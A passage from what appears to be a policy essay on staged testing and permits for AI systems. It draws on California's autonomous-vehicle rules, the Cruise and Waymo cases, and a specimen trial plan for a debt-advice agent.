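The required mileage is far too small to show that a car is safe. If a company drives 50,000 driverless miles without a serious crash, the true rate could still be as high as one every 17,000 miles or so, which is only a little more than a typical American drives in a year. Showing that a fleet causes no more deaths than average would take about 240 million miles without a death, because roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven on American roads. All the companies with testing permits drove a combined total of just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders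 in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The DMV therefore has to rely on the safety case and on its power to act after deployment.

It used that power against Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. Cruise's 2021 permit for driverless rides limited it to night hours and 30 miles an hour (Hawkins, *Cruise gets the green light to give driverless rides to passengers*). In August 2023 the CPUC let it charge for driverless rides at any hour in San Francisco. On 2 October a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The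 CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* also lists three Cruise permits as suspended.

No realistic amount of testing would reliably have produced that chain of events. The more worrying failure was that the regulator depended on the company to explain what had happened. The 2026 rules let the DMV immediately suspend a company's permit for misrepresenting safety information, as it did in 2023. They also require each car to keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but Cruise's car did some of the worst harm after the first impact. Companies must also describe how they collect and manage crash data, which may fill that gap.

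The new rules also let the DMV restrict part of a service, for example by area, road type or fleet size. On 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The DMV called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Under the rules, that term means a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the DMV waits for an investigation to finish.

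After the California DMV's restriction, Waymo could still test on freeways with trained specialists in the cars, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). In effect, the DMV moved freeway driving back to the first stage and left the rest of the service running. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo then paused freeway driving across the US. Regulators of other AI systems could likewise withdraw one use of a product instead of the whole product.

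California's limits still have gaps. The seven changes that need fresh approval include new areas, new road types and longer hours, but not new driving software or a larger fleet. A company could replace the AI that drives the car, or go from 100 cars to 3,000, without a new permit. Testing with a driver has almost no cap on fleet size, because a permit covers ten cars and a company can add up to ten more for each extra $50. For driverless testing, the permit's two-year term restarts whenever the DMV approves a change to the test, so a company that keeps expanding may never have to renew. However, each such change requires 25,000 more test miles and an updated safety case, which gives the DMV another chance to refuse.

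A company can also avoid the permit requirements for driverless cars. In 2025 Tesla began what it called a robotaxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area, using human drivers and driver-assistance software that state regulators do not consider fully autonomous, according to CBT News.

### The case for larger and longer tests

Limits can delay useful tools, and sometimes people die as a result. Suppose a medical AI tool would prevent one death a year for every 10,000 users, and two million people could use it. A six-month delay would lead to about 100 preventable deaths, which is a strong argument against delay if the tool works. If it has only a one-in-four chance of working that well, and otherwise does nothing, the expected number of deaths from the delay falls to 25, and any chance that the tool does harm lowers the figure further. Nobody knows those chances before the test, and experts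 can be badly wrong about them, as they were with tecovirimat. AI tools may well succeed more often than drugs do, which would raise the expected number of deaths from delay.

Small tests do miss rare harms. That is a reason for a larger second stage once the first has gone well, and for close monitoring after approval. It isn't a reason for open-ended growth, because catching a harm that affects one in a million users would take about three million users. A product with that many users has been deployed, even if its maker calls it a test, and a regulator would do better to approve it openly, with conditions.

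The hardest objection to answer is that someone whose repayment plan depends on an AI agent may be worse off if a regulator switches it off, even if the agent is mediocre. The organisers can reduce this harm by planning, before the first user joins, for the regulator to refuse approval. This mostly means keeping the old service open and setting aside money to pay for it.

### A specimen plan

A regulator might have written the plan below in March 2027 for the hypothetical debt-advice agent. It assumes that 60% of people who get a repayment plan from a human adviser keep it up for six months. A "serious error" is a repayment plan that would leave a household unable to pay for rent, food or energy, whether or not an adviser catches it.

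| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Do people keep up the agent's plans about as well as a human adviser's? |
| Months 1–2 | The agent drafts plans for 1,000 clients while advisers do the real work; outside testers try to trick it |
| Months 3–5 | 400 people use the agent |
| Months 6–14 | A lottery among 6,000 people on the waiting list gives 3,000 the agent and 3,000 a human adviser; three months to enrol, then six months to follow each person |
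| Human review | An adviser approves every plan before creditors see it |
| Leaving | Any user can switch to a human adviser within five working days |
| Updates | No changes in the main stage except urgent security repairs; any other change restarts the count |
| Stopping rule | The third serious error in the main stage ends use of the agent; one that gets past an adviser pauses enrolment |
| Money | No charge to users; the company sets aside £600,000 (£200 each) for human advice if the agent fails |
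| Data | The company may use the records to repair the agent, but not to train other products |
| Public register | The full plan before the first user joins; the results by month 16, whatever they are |
| Decision | By the end of month 16, by an official who has not worked with the company; no decision means no release |

The agent passes if it makes no more than two serious errors among the 3,000 people in its group and the results rule out its being more than four percentage points worse than the advisers. If it is as good as the advisers, a test with 3,000 people in each group has about an 88% chance of ruling out a gap that large. The original pilot, with 400 people in each group, was too small to do this because a test of that size can reliably detect only gaps of about ten points or more.

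A rule allowing no serious errors would reject a good agent, one that makes a serious error in one plan in 10,000, about a quarter of the time. With two allowed, that agent would almost certainly pass, while one that makes two serious errors in every 1,000 plans would have only about a 6% chance of passing. These figures treat users as independent, so the 3,000 users should come from many branches and use many different banks.

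To check that advisers keep reading carefully, the charity could slip 60 deliberately faulty plans into their queue and pause the test if they missed more than six. None of the faulty plans would reach a creditor.

If the regulator approves the agent, the approval should cover its use only with an adviser checking each plan, because that is what the test measured. To drop the advisers, the company would need a new test. The regulator could also limit the first year to 30,000 users, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one user in 10,000. These users would be customers of an approved product, and the company could charge them.
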